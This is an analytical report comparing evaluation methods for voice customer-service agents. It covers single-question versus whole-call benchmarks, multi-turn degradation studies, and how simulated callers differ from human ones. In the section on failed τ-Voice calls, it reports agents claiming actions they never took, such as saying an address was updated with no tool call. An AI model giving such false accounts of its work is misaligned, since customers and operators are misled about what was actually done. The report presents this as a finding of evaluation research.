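Automatic judges are also least reliable when agents have similar success rates. Bodhwani and colleagues found that their main judge ranked 25 agents in nearly the same order as their true task success. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs. Companies often have to choose between agents this close when they compare a new version with the current one.

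Even a clear lead may not carry over to other calls. The Pipecat agent came first in VAmoS Bench in July and last in VAmoS Energy in September, although it used the same text model and the same speech recognition and synthesis suppliers. A confidence interval covers chance variation on one set of calls, not how the ranking might change with a different task, a second request or a television in the background.

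## What whole-call scores show that single-question scores do not

Google released the voice model Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking in September 2026. *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the model scored 97.7% on Big Bench Audio (a set of single spoken questions), but 68.6% on τ-Voice and 35.1% on a newer set of banking calls. A company that saw only the first score might expect nearly every call to succeed.

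These tests differ in more than whether they involve a conversation. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes Big Bench Audio as 1,000 recorded questions of four kinds. The model has to decide whether an argument is valid, whether a series of steps leads back to the start, how many fruits are in a list, or who is telling the truth. Each recording contains all the information needed to answer, and the model answers once. Three of the four kinds have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get more than a third right.

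In the banking calls, the agent has to find the bank's rules in a collection of 698 documents. Text models also score low on these tasks. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports a score of 38.1% for that text model, and Barres, in *news*, reports that the best text agent improved from 25.5% to 37.4% between March and May 2026. Speech therefore probably explains little of the low score of 35.1%. That score is also imprecise, because Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs each of the 97 banking tasks only once. On that basis, 35.1% would be 34 successful calls, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 45%.

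### The same models on both tests

Artificial Analysis publishes question and call scores for the same models. These are some of the results from the Chinese edition of its leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, in November 2026, in per cent:

| Model | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 98.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 90.1 | 74.5 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5 | 71.6 |
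| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 97.7 | 68.6 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 89.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 99.2 | 54.6 |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 98.8 | 47.6 |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Mini | 75.9 | 46.8 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 96.6 | 39.8 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 81.4 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7 | 30.1 |

The leaderboard does not state which version of τ-Voice each score comes from, so small differences between models in the last column mean little.

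Single-question scores correlate with whole-call scores at about 0.67 across the 24 models that have both, and models that do badly on questions mostly do badly on calls. But the questions have become too easy to separate the best models. Nine models score above 95% on them, and those nine range from 35.9% to 79.9% on whole calls.

Related models can differ much more on one score than on the other. GPT-Realtime-2 scores 15 points higher than GPT-Realtime-1.5 on single questions but only one point higher on whole calls. With Google's models, Extended Thinking adds 6 points on questions and 38 on calls. When GPT-Live-1 uses Astra at medium reasoning effort as its text model instead of Sol at low effort, its score rises by one point on questions and 15 on calls. A developer who compared these two text models only by question score would see almost no reason to pay for the stronger one.

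Some of the difficulty appears even in tests without tools or a live caller. Audio MultiChallenge gives a model an earlier conversation and scores one reply. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live model evaluation* reports that the model scored 36.1% on this test with high reasoning effort, compared with 96.6% on Big Bench Audio. The two tests also contain different problems, and a tester would have to keep the problems the same to measure how much the conversation itself lowers the score.

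### The same instruction, whole or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this with text models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one instruction, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, when the correct answer is five.

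Each model received the instruction in three forms:

- the original, in one message
- all the pieces, as a list in one message
- the pieces over several messages, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user and choosing which piece fitted best next

The list is there to check whether splitting and rewording the instruction made it harder. It did so only slightly, as scores with the list averaged 95% of those with the original across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations. When the pieces were spread over several messages, scores averaged 61% of those with the original.

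In one group of tasks, the model has to write commands for other software, much as a customer-service agent does when it uses its tools. When the pieces came one by one, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7% to 62.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8% to 36.3%, although both did slightly better with the list than with the original. The true drop may be larger, because the conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a model that received the pieces one by one could make several attempts.

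Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times in each form and used the spread of the scores to separate two kinds of decline:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude describes how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability describes how far its worst runs fall below them. Spreading the instruction over several messages lowered aptitude by 16% and more than doubled unreliability. These measures are coarse when a task can only pass or fail. A model that succeeds in five of ten runs has an aptitude of 100, the same as one that always succeeds, and an unreliability of 100. The small fall in aptitude means that the models could often still solve the task, but neither aptitude nor pass@k shows whether a particular user could count on them to do so.

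The models often answered too early, filled gaps with guesses and then held on to their earlier answers. They also gave too little weight to the middle of the conversation. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the decline.

Forgetting cannot fully explain the lower score. When the user repeated every piece of the instruction in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it scored with the original instruction. After that final message, the conversation contained all the facts, along with the model's earlier attempts.

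A customer-service agent has some protection against this. Its policy lists what it must find out before it acts, whereas Laban and colleagues did not tell the models that more information was coming. The agent can also ask the caller a question and get an answer. The study therefore identifies a weakness that a call can expose, but its 39% figure is a poor forecast of how much an agent's performance will drop on the telephone.

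### Repeats with newer models

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in September 2026 with five models. When the models received the instruction in pieces instead of in its original form, scores fell by 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. As in the earlier comparison, the model that scored highest with the original instruction, in this case Grok, did not have the smallest fall.

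The two newest OpenAI and xAI models lost less than the older GPT-4o, which suggests some progress, but comparing them directly with the models of 2025 would exaggerate it. Both studies tested GPT-4o, and its average fell by about 28 points in the study by Laban and colleagues, nine more than in the repeat by Li and colleagues. The repeat may be a milder test, because it used a somewhat different set of instructions and reduced the randomness of the models' replies.

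They also tested whether a model's earlier replies make its final answer worse. They replaced all those replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write the final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that require commands to software but fell by 13 on programming tasks, presumably because the earlier replies there contained useful code. On pass-or-fail tasks, the change fixed 51% of the failed conversations and made 15% of the successful ones fail.

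Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of those improvements were probably luck, because the researchers had chosen bad conversations and given the models several new chances at each. They repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, and only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Still, the gain of 22 points on software commands is large and fits what happened to Mei Patel, whose agent invented an email address early in the call and then had to recover from it.

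Two other studies from 2026 found similar declines. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* tested systems that search documents before they answer, as a banking agent must. All the search methods did worse on average when the question came in pieces, partly because searching with a fragment of the question returns different documents. *ThReadMed-QA* used real patients' follow-up questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. This study is closer to real use but less conclusive, since a follow-up question may be harder than the one before it.

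### The same tasks in writing and by voice

τ-Voice took its 278 tasks from the text benchmark τ²-bench, so voice agents' scores can be compared with text agents' scores. In the March 2026 results of Ray and colleagues, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in writing. The three voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with noise, accents and interruptions. The table lists each voice agent's percentage score with clean audio, followed by its score under difficult conditions.

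| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | OpenAI, voice | xAI, voice | Google, voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 85 | 54 | 49 / 35 | 51 / 38 | 31 / 26 |
| Shop | 81 | 76 | 71 / 45 | 48 / 39 | 45 / 30 |
| Airline | 83 | 53 | 48 / 40 | 46 / 36 | 28 / 30 |
| Telephone service | 90 | 34 | 28 / 21 | 58 / 40 | 20 / 18 |

The voice agents are GPT Realtime 1.5, Grok Voice Agent and Gemini Live 2.5 Flash Native Audio, from December 2025 to February 2026.

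The fall from 85% to 51% reflects a change of model as well as the change from writing to speech. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which can work through a problem silently before it replies. GPT-4.1 is not, and its 54% in writing is only three points above the best voice agent's score with clean audio. On the telephone-service tasks, xAI's voice agent did much better than GPT-4.1 did in writing. Much of the gap in early 2026 therefore probably came from a difference in reasoning. Testing one model on the same tasks in writing and in speech would show more fairly how much speech lowers scores.

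### Where the calls went wrong

To find out why calls failed, two reviewers labelled the first serious error in each of 91 failed calls. About half of the calls involved tasks that text models completed but most voice agents failed even with clean audio. The rest involved tasks that most voice agents completed with clean audio but failed under difficult conditions.

| First serious error | Hard even in clean audio | Hard only in difficult conditions |
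| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's reasoning | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented something | 6 | 6 |
| Agent went silent or misjudged when to speak | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller's error | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

Reasoning mistakes were slightly more common than mishearing, 29 to 26. Agents made things up, including actions they had not taken. In one call, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having made a tool call. Agents also forgot requests, and Sierra notes that they often complete one part of a request and leave out the rest.

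A good test of single utterances could catch many of the mishearings if it included names and email addresses. It could also catch some of the reasoning errors. But it would miss forgotten requests and actions the agent claimed to have taken but hadn't.

These counts do not describe voice agents' failures in general. Ray and colleagues chose tasks that text models could complete, which left out tasks that are hard in any medium. The reviewers initially disagreed about 15 of the 91 calls. Because they labelled only the first serious error, the counts do not show how often an agent misheard a name and later forgot a request.

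### Two versions, two testers

On Sierra's leaderboard for the first version of τ-Voice, the best score rose from 30%, for an OpenAI model from August 2025, to 67% in April 2026, for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. That is about 79% of the best text score. Ray and colleagues attribute the last jump, of 29 points in about two months, to explicit reasoning in xAI's voice model. The large difference between Google's two Gemini 3.8 Live models is consistent with that explanation. But in the study by Laban and colleagues, the two reasoning models lost about as much as the others when the instruction came in pieces, so these gains don't show that reasoning prevents that decline.

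Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same Grok model a much lower score in June, 52.1%, though this was still the highest in that comparison. It gave the model 97.1% on Big Bench Audio. Artificial Analysis also used the first version of τ-Voice, with GPT-4.1 as the caller, but made its own voices from prompts based on Sierra's. It is not clear whether the different voices explain the 15-point difference. The two testers' scores for GPT-Realtime-1.5 were close, at 35% and 38.8%.

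Artificial Analysis has since adopted τ-Voice 2.0 and warns that its scores are not comparable with those from version 1. The main differences between its two tests are these:

| | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, shop and telephone-service tasks | 50, 114 and 114 | 50 of each |
| Model that writes the caller's words | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
| Voices | Two standard, five with other accents or ages | Two |

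In version 2.0, Artificial Analysis also discards a call if the simulated caller contradicts its instructions, and runs it again up to three times. The time limit is 40 minutes, twice as long as in the study by Ray and colleagues. Fewer accents, fewer caller errors and more time should all make success more likely, even if the agents have not improved. The choice of tasks could raise or lower scores. Sierra also corrected many of the airline, shop and telephone-service tasks in March 2026, which can affect comparisons over time.

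Version 2.0 tests GPT-Live-1 differently from other agents. Its simulated caller generates replies in real time, and the voice model receives extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to its text model. These settings come from Sierra and are reasonable because GPT-Live-1 cannot use a paused clock, but they mean its scores are not fully comparable with those of other agents.

*Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026) reports that by October 2026, GPT-Live-1 with Astra had scored 74.5% on τ-Voice and the new Grok Voice 3.0, from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), had scored 71.6%. Artificial Analysis measured both. Voice agents have clearly improved a great deal since March, but the successive scores of 38%, 52.1%, 67% and 74.5% come from more than one tester and perhaps more than one version, so they are a poor measure of how fast.

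### Why GPT-Live-1 scored 84.7% in one test and 39.2% in another

GPT-Live-1 has an even higher score on Sierra's leaderboard, 84.7% on English tasks. He and colleagues cite this score, which probably comes from version 2.0. On VAmoS Energy, the benchmark in which callers make two to four requests, Meyer and colleagues measured 39.2% for the same voice model in September 2026.

The number of requests per call could account for much of the difference. If GPT-Live-1 handled each request in VAmoS Energy with its 84.7% success rate on whole τ-Voice calls, and failures were independent, it would complete 72% of calls with two requests, 61% with three and 51% with four. With VAmoS Energy's mix of calls, that gives about 55% overall. This is only a rough illustration, because a τ-Voice call may itself contain several requests. The deliberately difficult calls and background television in VAmoS Energy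 probably lowered the score further.

The score also depends on the text model behind the voice, which was GPT-5.6 Terra in VAmoS Energy. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the choice between Astra and Sol and their reasoning effort changed the result by 15 points, so a stronger text model might have raised the 39.2% considerably. OpenAI advises developers to choose a cheaper model for simple, frequent tasks and a stronger one for complex problems, so different companies' "GPT-Live-1" agents may differ greatly in ability.

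Scores can be higher on easier tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that the best voice agent succeeded in 94.7% of short tasks with human callers.

Difficulty and the text model do not fully explain the scores. Gemini 3.8 Live, without Extended Thinking, scored 40.1% in VAmoS Energy, about the same as GPT-Live-1. On τ-Voice, Artificial Analysis gives it 30.1%, about half of what GPT-Live-1 scores even with Sol. If VAmoS Energy were just a harder version of the same test, Gemini should have scored lower than GPT-Live-1 there too. The weaker text model may have lowered GPT-Live-1's score in VAmoS Energy, or Gemini may handle an electricity company's billing line better than τ-Voice's airline, shop and telephone-service tasks. Running both agents on both benchmarks, with the same text model behind GPT-Live-1 each time, would help separate these explanations.

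## Whether simulated callers stand in for real ones

Every score from a simulated call depends partly on the program that plays the customer. The program may depart from its scenario, or it may follow the scenario and still behave unlike a person, for example by giving its order number before the agent has asked for it. Testers can find departures from the scenario in the call records, but they have to compare the program with people to learn whether it behaves like a person.

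### How often the caller departs from its scenario

Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed τ-Voice calls and blamed the simulated caller for 21% of the failures on tasks that were hard even with clean audio, and for 10% of those on tasks that were hard only under difficult conditions. The caller reasoned incorrectly in ten of these 14 calls and ended the other four too early. Most of the failures were therefore the agents' own. But the review covered only failed calls, so it could not show how often a caller's mistake had helped an agent succeed.

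Meyer and colleagues looked for caller errors in successful calls too. They removed 305 of the 4,200 calls in VAmoS Energy (7.3%) because the simulated caller had departed from its instructions. These included 85 of Vapi's 300 calls but only six of LiveKit's. Vapi's agent used filler phrases while its tools were running, which led the caller to hang up even though it had been instructed to wait. The rate of caller errors therefore depends on the agent as well as the caller.

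In EVA-Bench, Bogavelli and colleagues reran 12.0% of calls across four agents after automatic checks, almost always because the simulated caller had not followed its instructions. Garbled speech caused fewer than 4% of the reruns.

The caller in Joi-Bench-Task did much better, carrying out 699 of 700 planned behaviours. In the one exception, the agent kept making wrong tool calls and asking about the same detail until time ran out. The caller also answered all 92 of the agents' clarifying questions, according to He and colleagues. Separate software decides when this caller acts, which probably helps. But the 699 successes cover only planned behaviours, so a caller that interrupted as planned but added something false could still count as a success. The four benchmarks' error rates are not comparable because each team defined errors differently.

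Bogavelli and colleagues also had seven people read and listen to 50 of the airline conversations. The reviewers judged whether a real customer might say such things, whether the voice sounded human, and whether the caller had kept to its goal. All 50 conversations passed on all three, but with a sample that small, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. Because the reviewers judged each conversation separately, they could have passed 50 polite, well-organised callers, even though 50 real customers would probably include some who were vague or cross.

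### Why testers remove successes as well as failures

If a simulated caller mistakenly skips a difficult request or states a figure that the agent should have looked up, the agent may pass a call it would otherwise have failed. If testers removed only the failed calls with caller errors, the score would be too high because these passes would remain, while removing only the passed calls with caller errors would make the score too low because failures caused by the caller would remain.

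Meyer and colleagues therefore removed both. They excluded 402 calls in all, including 60 with wrong verdicts and 37 that the platform had lost, and 36 of the 402 had passed. GPT-Live 1 had 40 of its 300 calls excluded, ten of which had passed. Its score under each rule would be:

| Calls removed | Passed | Completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 112 of 300 | 37.3% |
| Only failed calls | 112 of 270 | 41.5% |
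| Only passed calls | 102 of 290 | 35.2% |
| Both | 102 of 260 | 39.2% |

The choice of which calls to exclude could have changed the ranking. None of Gemini 3.8 Live's 16 excluded calls had passed, so it scores 40.1% whether testers exclude all such calls or only those that failed. If they had excluded only those that failed, GPT-Live would have moved ahead of it.

Testers can introduce this bias without meaning to, because they have more reason to investigate a failed call than a successful one. Checking every call before scoring it, as EVA-Bench does, avoids the problem.

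### Changing the model that plays the customer

A simulated caller affects the agent's score even when it makes no obvious mistakes. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the language model that played the customer. They ran each version three times on the 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, in text rather than speech.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's average success |
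| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The range of almost nine points is wider than the gap between many competing agents. Sonnet 4.5 may follow its instructions better than the older models, but Seshadri and colleagues point out that newer models may also have seen the benchmark's tasks during training.

A score is hard to interpret without knowing which simulated caller was used. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 beat the company's older Advanced Voice Mode on an internal variant of τ³-Voice's telephone-service tasks. According to a footnote, OpenAI used a customised simulated caller powered by its latest reasoning models. The comparison between the two voice systems may be fair if both faced the same simulated caller, but neither score should be compared with results from the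 benchmark's standard one.

### Putting people in the customer's place

Three studies, all using text models, have compared simulated users with people. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 annotated conversations in which people used language models for maths tutoring or writing documents. They tested whether simulators wrote messages like the people's and rated the assistants as the people did. The simulators that agreed closely with human judgments, with a Spearman correlation of 0.7 on both tasks, had a profile of the user that included traits such as background and message style.

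Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the order is identical, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. If people ranked five assistants and a simulator moved their third choice to first place but otherwise kept their order, ρ would be 0.7. That is good evidence for simulated users in general. But tutoring and writing are a long way from a returns desk, where the agent has to follow a policy and change records.

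Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people playing the customer in shop tasks. They first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, for a total of 18. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of these tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

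If the simulated customer had predicted the results perfectly, the agent would have averaged 50% with people. With the American participants it averaged 45.2%, which is fairly close, but larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed only 39.0%. To stop such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues average their sizes:

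calibration error = Σ w_i · |human_i − simulated_i|

Here human_i and simulated_i are the success rates at difficulty level i, and w_i is the share of human conversations at that level. The gaps at the two levels above are 30.8 and 21.0 points. Across all six levels, the average gap for American participants was 15.1 points.

Some of that gap would have appeared even if people behaved exactly like the simulator. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%), so some of the tasks in the 0% group probably failed every time by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%, but that result comes from only three tasks.

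### Differences between groups of speakers

The simulated customer predicted results better for some people than for others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most groups. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
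| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The 11-point gap between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, although only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group took part. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

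The agent made the right tool call with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English and 32.2% for the simulated customer. A company that tested only with the simulated customer would not have noticed that its agent served one group much worse than another. The participants typed, so their accents cannot explain the gap, but accents could widen it on the telephone.

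### Customers who make it too easy

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison between people and 31 simulators. They had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks, with three people doing each task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, and its success rate reached 77.8% with the most helpful one.

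The simulated customers wrote longer and politer messages than people did. These are the percentages of messages with each feature:

| Feature | People | GPT-4o as customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Changes approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Seshadri and colleagues also found that their simulated customer was about twice as polite as people and asked questions about twice as often. Simulators tend to give more details at once. A person might begin by asking for help with a return, whereas a simulated customer may open with a name, email address and order number, so the agent doesn't have to ask for them. When the agent makes a mistake, people are more likely to complain, while simulators are more likely to politely try another approach. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents.

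Four of the simulators were small models trained to imitate users or sound human. The agent did worse with these than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A low agent score therefore doesn't show that the simulated customer was realistic.

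For each behaviour, Zhou and colleagues score the similarity between a simulator's rate M and the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness this gives 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48 out of 100. The overall score is the mean of six numbers: the averages of four groups of such scores, a score for how well the task results match, and a score for how well the ratings match. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

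However, a simulated caller with an unrealistic style can still produce realistic results. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, yet its calibration error was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between different groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a more human style, at 47.3, but a calibration error of 17.2 points. Calibration error is measured on tasks grouped by difficulty, so errors on individual tasks can cancel within a group. Even so, a company that mainly wants to know how often tasks succeed should compare the simulated results with those from real people before putting much effort into making the caller ruder.

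Better instructions may not help either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people had behaved and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues made a narrower change, limiting the simulated customer's politeness, which improved its predictions for some of the groups it had predicted worst.

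### People playing a part

The people in both customer-service studies were also following a script. They had no jigsaw to exchange and no flight to catch, and most of them were taking part for pay. This may explain some of the difference from simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who had caused the failure:

| Cause of failure | Simulated customer | Human participant |
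| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Seshadri and colleagues take the human errors as a sign of the ambiguity and misunderstanding that real users bring. That is partly right, but a participant can also fail the task by overlooking a line of the instructions, whereas a real customer already knows why she is calling. She may, however, be angrier than a paid participant or less willing to look for an order number. Role-players could therefore make an agent's job look harder or easier than it is.

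The simulated customer's share of 40.0% is also well above the 10% to 21% that Ray and colleagues found in τ-Voice. Seshadri and colleagues used an older model as the customer and included tasks that the agent had never completed with that customer. Ray and colleagues examined only tasks that text models could complete or that most voice agents had completed with clean audio. Both differences would tend to raise the customer's share in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

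### The Speech Agent Arena

The comparisons so far were in writing, but Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) introduced a test in which people speak to voice agents. The callers are paid participants screened by an outside company. Each caller attempts an assigned scenario with two unidentified agents, then chooses the better conversation. The success rate counts only the 15 of 35 scenarios that require tools. In August 2026, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had the highest rate, 94.7%.

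Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* shows how hard one of the tasks is. The caller plays Joanne Mitchell, a new patient who wants a dental check-up on Tuesday at 9:30, or on the earliest available morning if that time is taken. She has her member number ready. The agent has to find her registration, check the calendar and book one appointment. Four demonstration calls each took between two and just over three minutes. In another scenario, the caller has to order two different pizzas and a side dish for less than $45.

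The scoring is also fairly lenient. According to Artificial Analysis' methodology, a language model first removes conversations in which the participant abandoned or changed the task, and a second check then tests whether the agent made the right final tool call. Earlier mistakes do not count against the agent if the final call is correct, and neither do plausible misspellings of names that the caller did not spell out. In VAmoS Energy, by contrast, the agent must handle two to four requests chosen for their difficulty, and it fails if it does not read out an email address when it should.

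Six systems appear in both tests. The table uses each system's best setting in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*.

| System | Arena, human callers | VAmoS Energy, simulated callers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 | 94.7% | 44.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 91.5% | 37.9% |
| ElevenLabs | 90.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 89.8% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 74.6% | 25.6% |
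| Deepgram | 73.7% | 19.8% |

The gap of about 50 points between the columns is almost no evidence of how people differ from simulated callers, because the tasks and scoring are so different. The systems rank in the same order in both columns, but this is partly luck. The second, third and fourth systems are too close together in the Arena to separate, and ElevenLabs and Deepgram used different text models in the two tests. Still, the first four systems are clearly ahead of the last two in both tests.

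The agent that scores higher with simulated callers does not always score higher with human ones. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus scored 54.6% on τ-Voice, against 39.8% for GPT-Realtime-2, but with the Arena's human callers Qwen scored 77.8% and GPT-Realtime-2 scored 89.8%. Either the simulated caller or τ-Voice's harder tasks could have favoured Qwen. Separating these explanations would require giving the same spoken tasks to people and to a simulated caller. Ray and colleagues list a study with human users among their future work.

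The Arena can also measure something that simulated callers are poor at judging, which is whether people like talking to an agent. It expresses preferences as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the highest rating, 1,046, while Grok had 908. Based on these ratings, people would prefer Gemini to Grok about 69% of the time, although Gemini's task completion rate was 20 percentage points lower. Artificial Analysis noticed that the most popular agents tended to reply quickly and sound natural, and that some conversations sounded successful even though the final tool call had failed.

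### The case for simulated callers

Testing with people is slow and expensive. Seshadri and colleagues allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four written conversations. At that pace, people would need about 650 hours to make the 4,200 calls in VAmoS Energy, which a program can make overnight. A company would also need to repeat the tests whenever it changed its agent.

A program can also repeat a call more exactly than a person can, so testers can give every agent the same noise or the same question at the same point. They can also simulate situations that are rare or would be unsafe to try on customers, such as a payment that fails halfway through.

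A polite, well-prepared simulated caller may inflate some agents' scores more than others', which could mislead a company choosing between them. If the caller raised every agent's success rate by ten points, the ranking would stay the same. But suppose one agent asks for a missing order number and another guesses it. A caller who always gives the number at the start makes them look equally good, and the company may choose the one that guesses.

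The studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues provide little evidence on whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as people do, because each drew its main results from a single agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend, as a compromise, comparing many agents with simulated users and then having people do a smaller set of tasks. These tasks should cover every subject area and include both easy and hard ones, and testers should report whether the ranking stays the same. Agreement between several simulated users also makes it less likely that a result depends on the habits of one model, although the models could share a flaw, such as being too polite.

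### Who runs the tests

Many of these tests come from companies that sell related products. Three of the four people who wrote the τ-Voice paper work at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. ServiceNow, which developed EVA-Bench, also sells agents. Everyone who worked on VAmoS Energy is affiliated with Veris AI, which sells simulation. A company that sells simulated calls benefits from the finding that agents fail in ways only a simulated call reveals.

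That does not make the finding wrong. Sierra and ServiceNow have released their benchmarks' code, and Veris AI has published its agents' code and a table of every system's excluded calls, which made it possible to work out how the exclusions affected GPT-Live. But in each of the four audits of simulated callers, the team that built the caller also ran the audit and decided what counted as a caller error, so an outside audit would be useful.

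*Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) has a more direct conflict of interest, because three of the five researchers work at Evalion, one of the three commercial voice-agent testing platforms it compares. Evalion came first, ahead of Coval and Cekura.

Each platform made test calls to a commercial agent that answers questions about loans. Human judges then compared pairs of calls and chose the one that followed the scenario better, sounded more natural or fitted the caller's personality better. In a second test, the platforms assessed 60 conversations, and the researchers compared the results with human assessments.

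| Platform | Quality of simulated calls (0–100) | Agreement with human verdicts | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evalion | 61.0 | 86.7% | 0.92 |
| Coval | 48.9 | 62.7% | 0.73 |
| Cekura | 43.0 | 75.7% | 0.84 |

F1 combines precision, the share of a platform's alarms that are justified, with recall, the share of real problems that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The paper's summary makes Evalion's lead look larger than it is. It compares Evalion's F1 of 0.92 with "0.73 for others", but 0.73 is Coval's score and Cekura's is 0.84. For simulated calls, it quotes Cekura's 0.43 and leaves out Coval's better result.

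The study's 21,600 human judgments also cover only 45 simulated calls. Having more judges makes the verdict on each call more reliable but doesn't show how a platform would do on other calls. The differences are large enough to suggest that platforms vary a good deal, but a company should be cautious about choosing one on this evidence. The judges compared simulated calls only with each other, so even the winning platform's simulated callers may be unlike the lender's customers. For a more useful test, a company with recordings of its own calls could mix them with simulated ones and ask people which are real.
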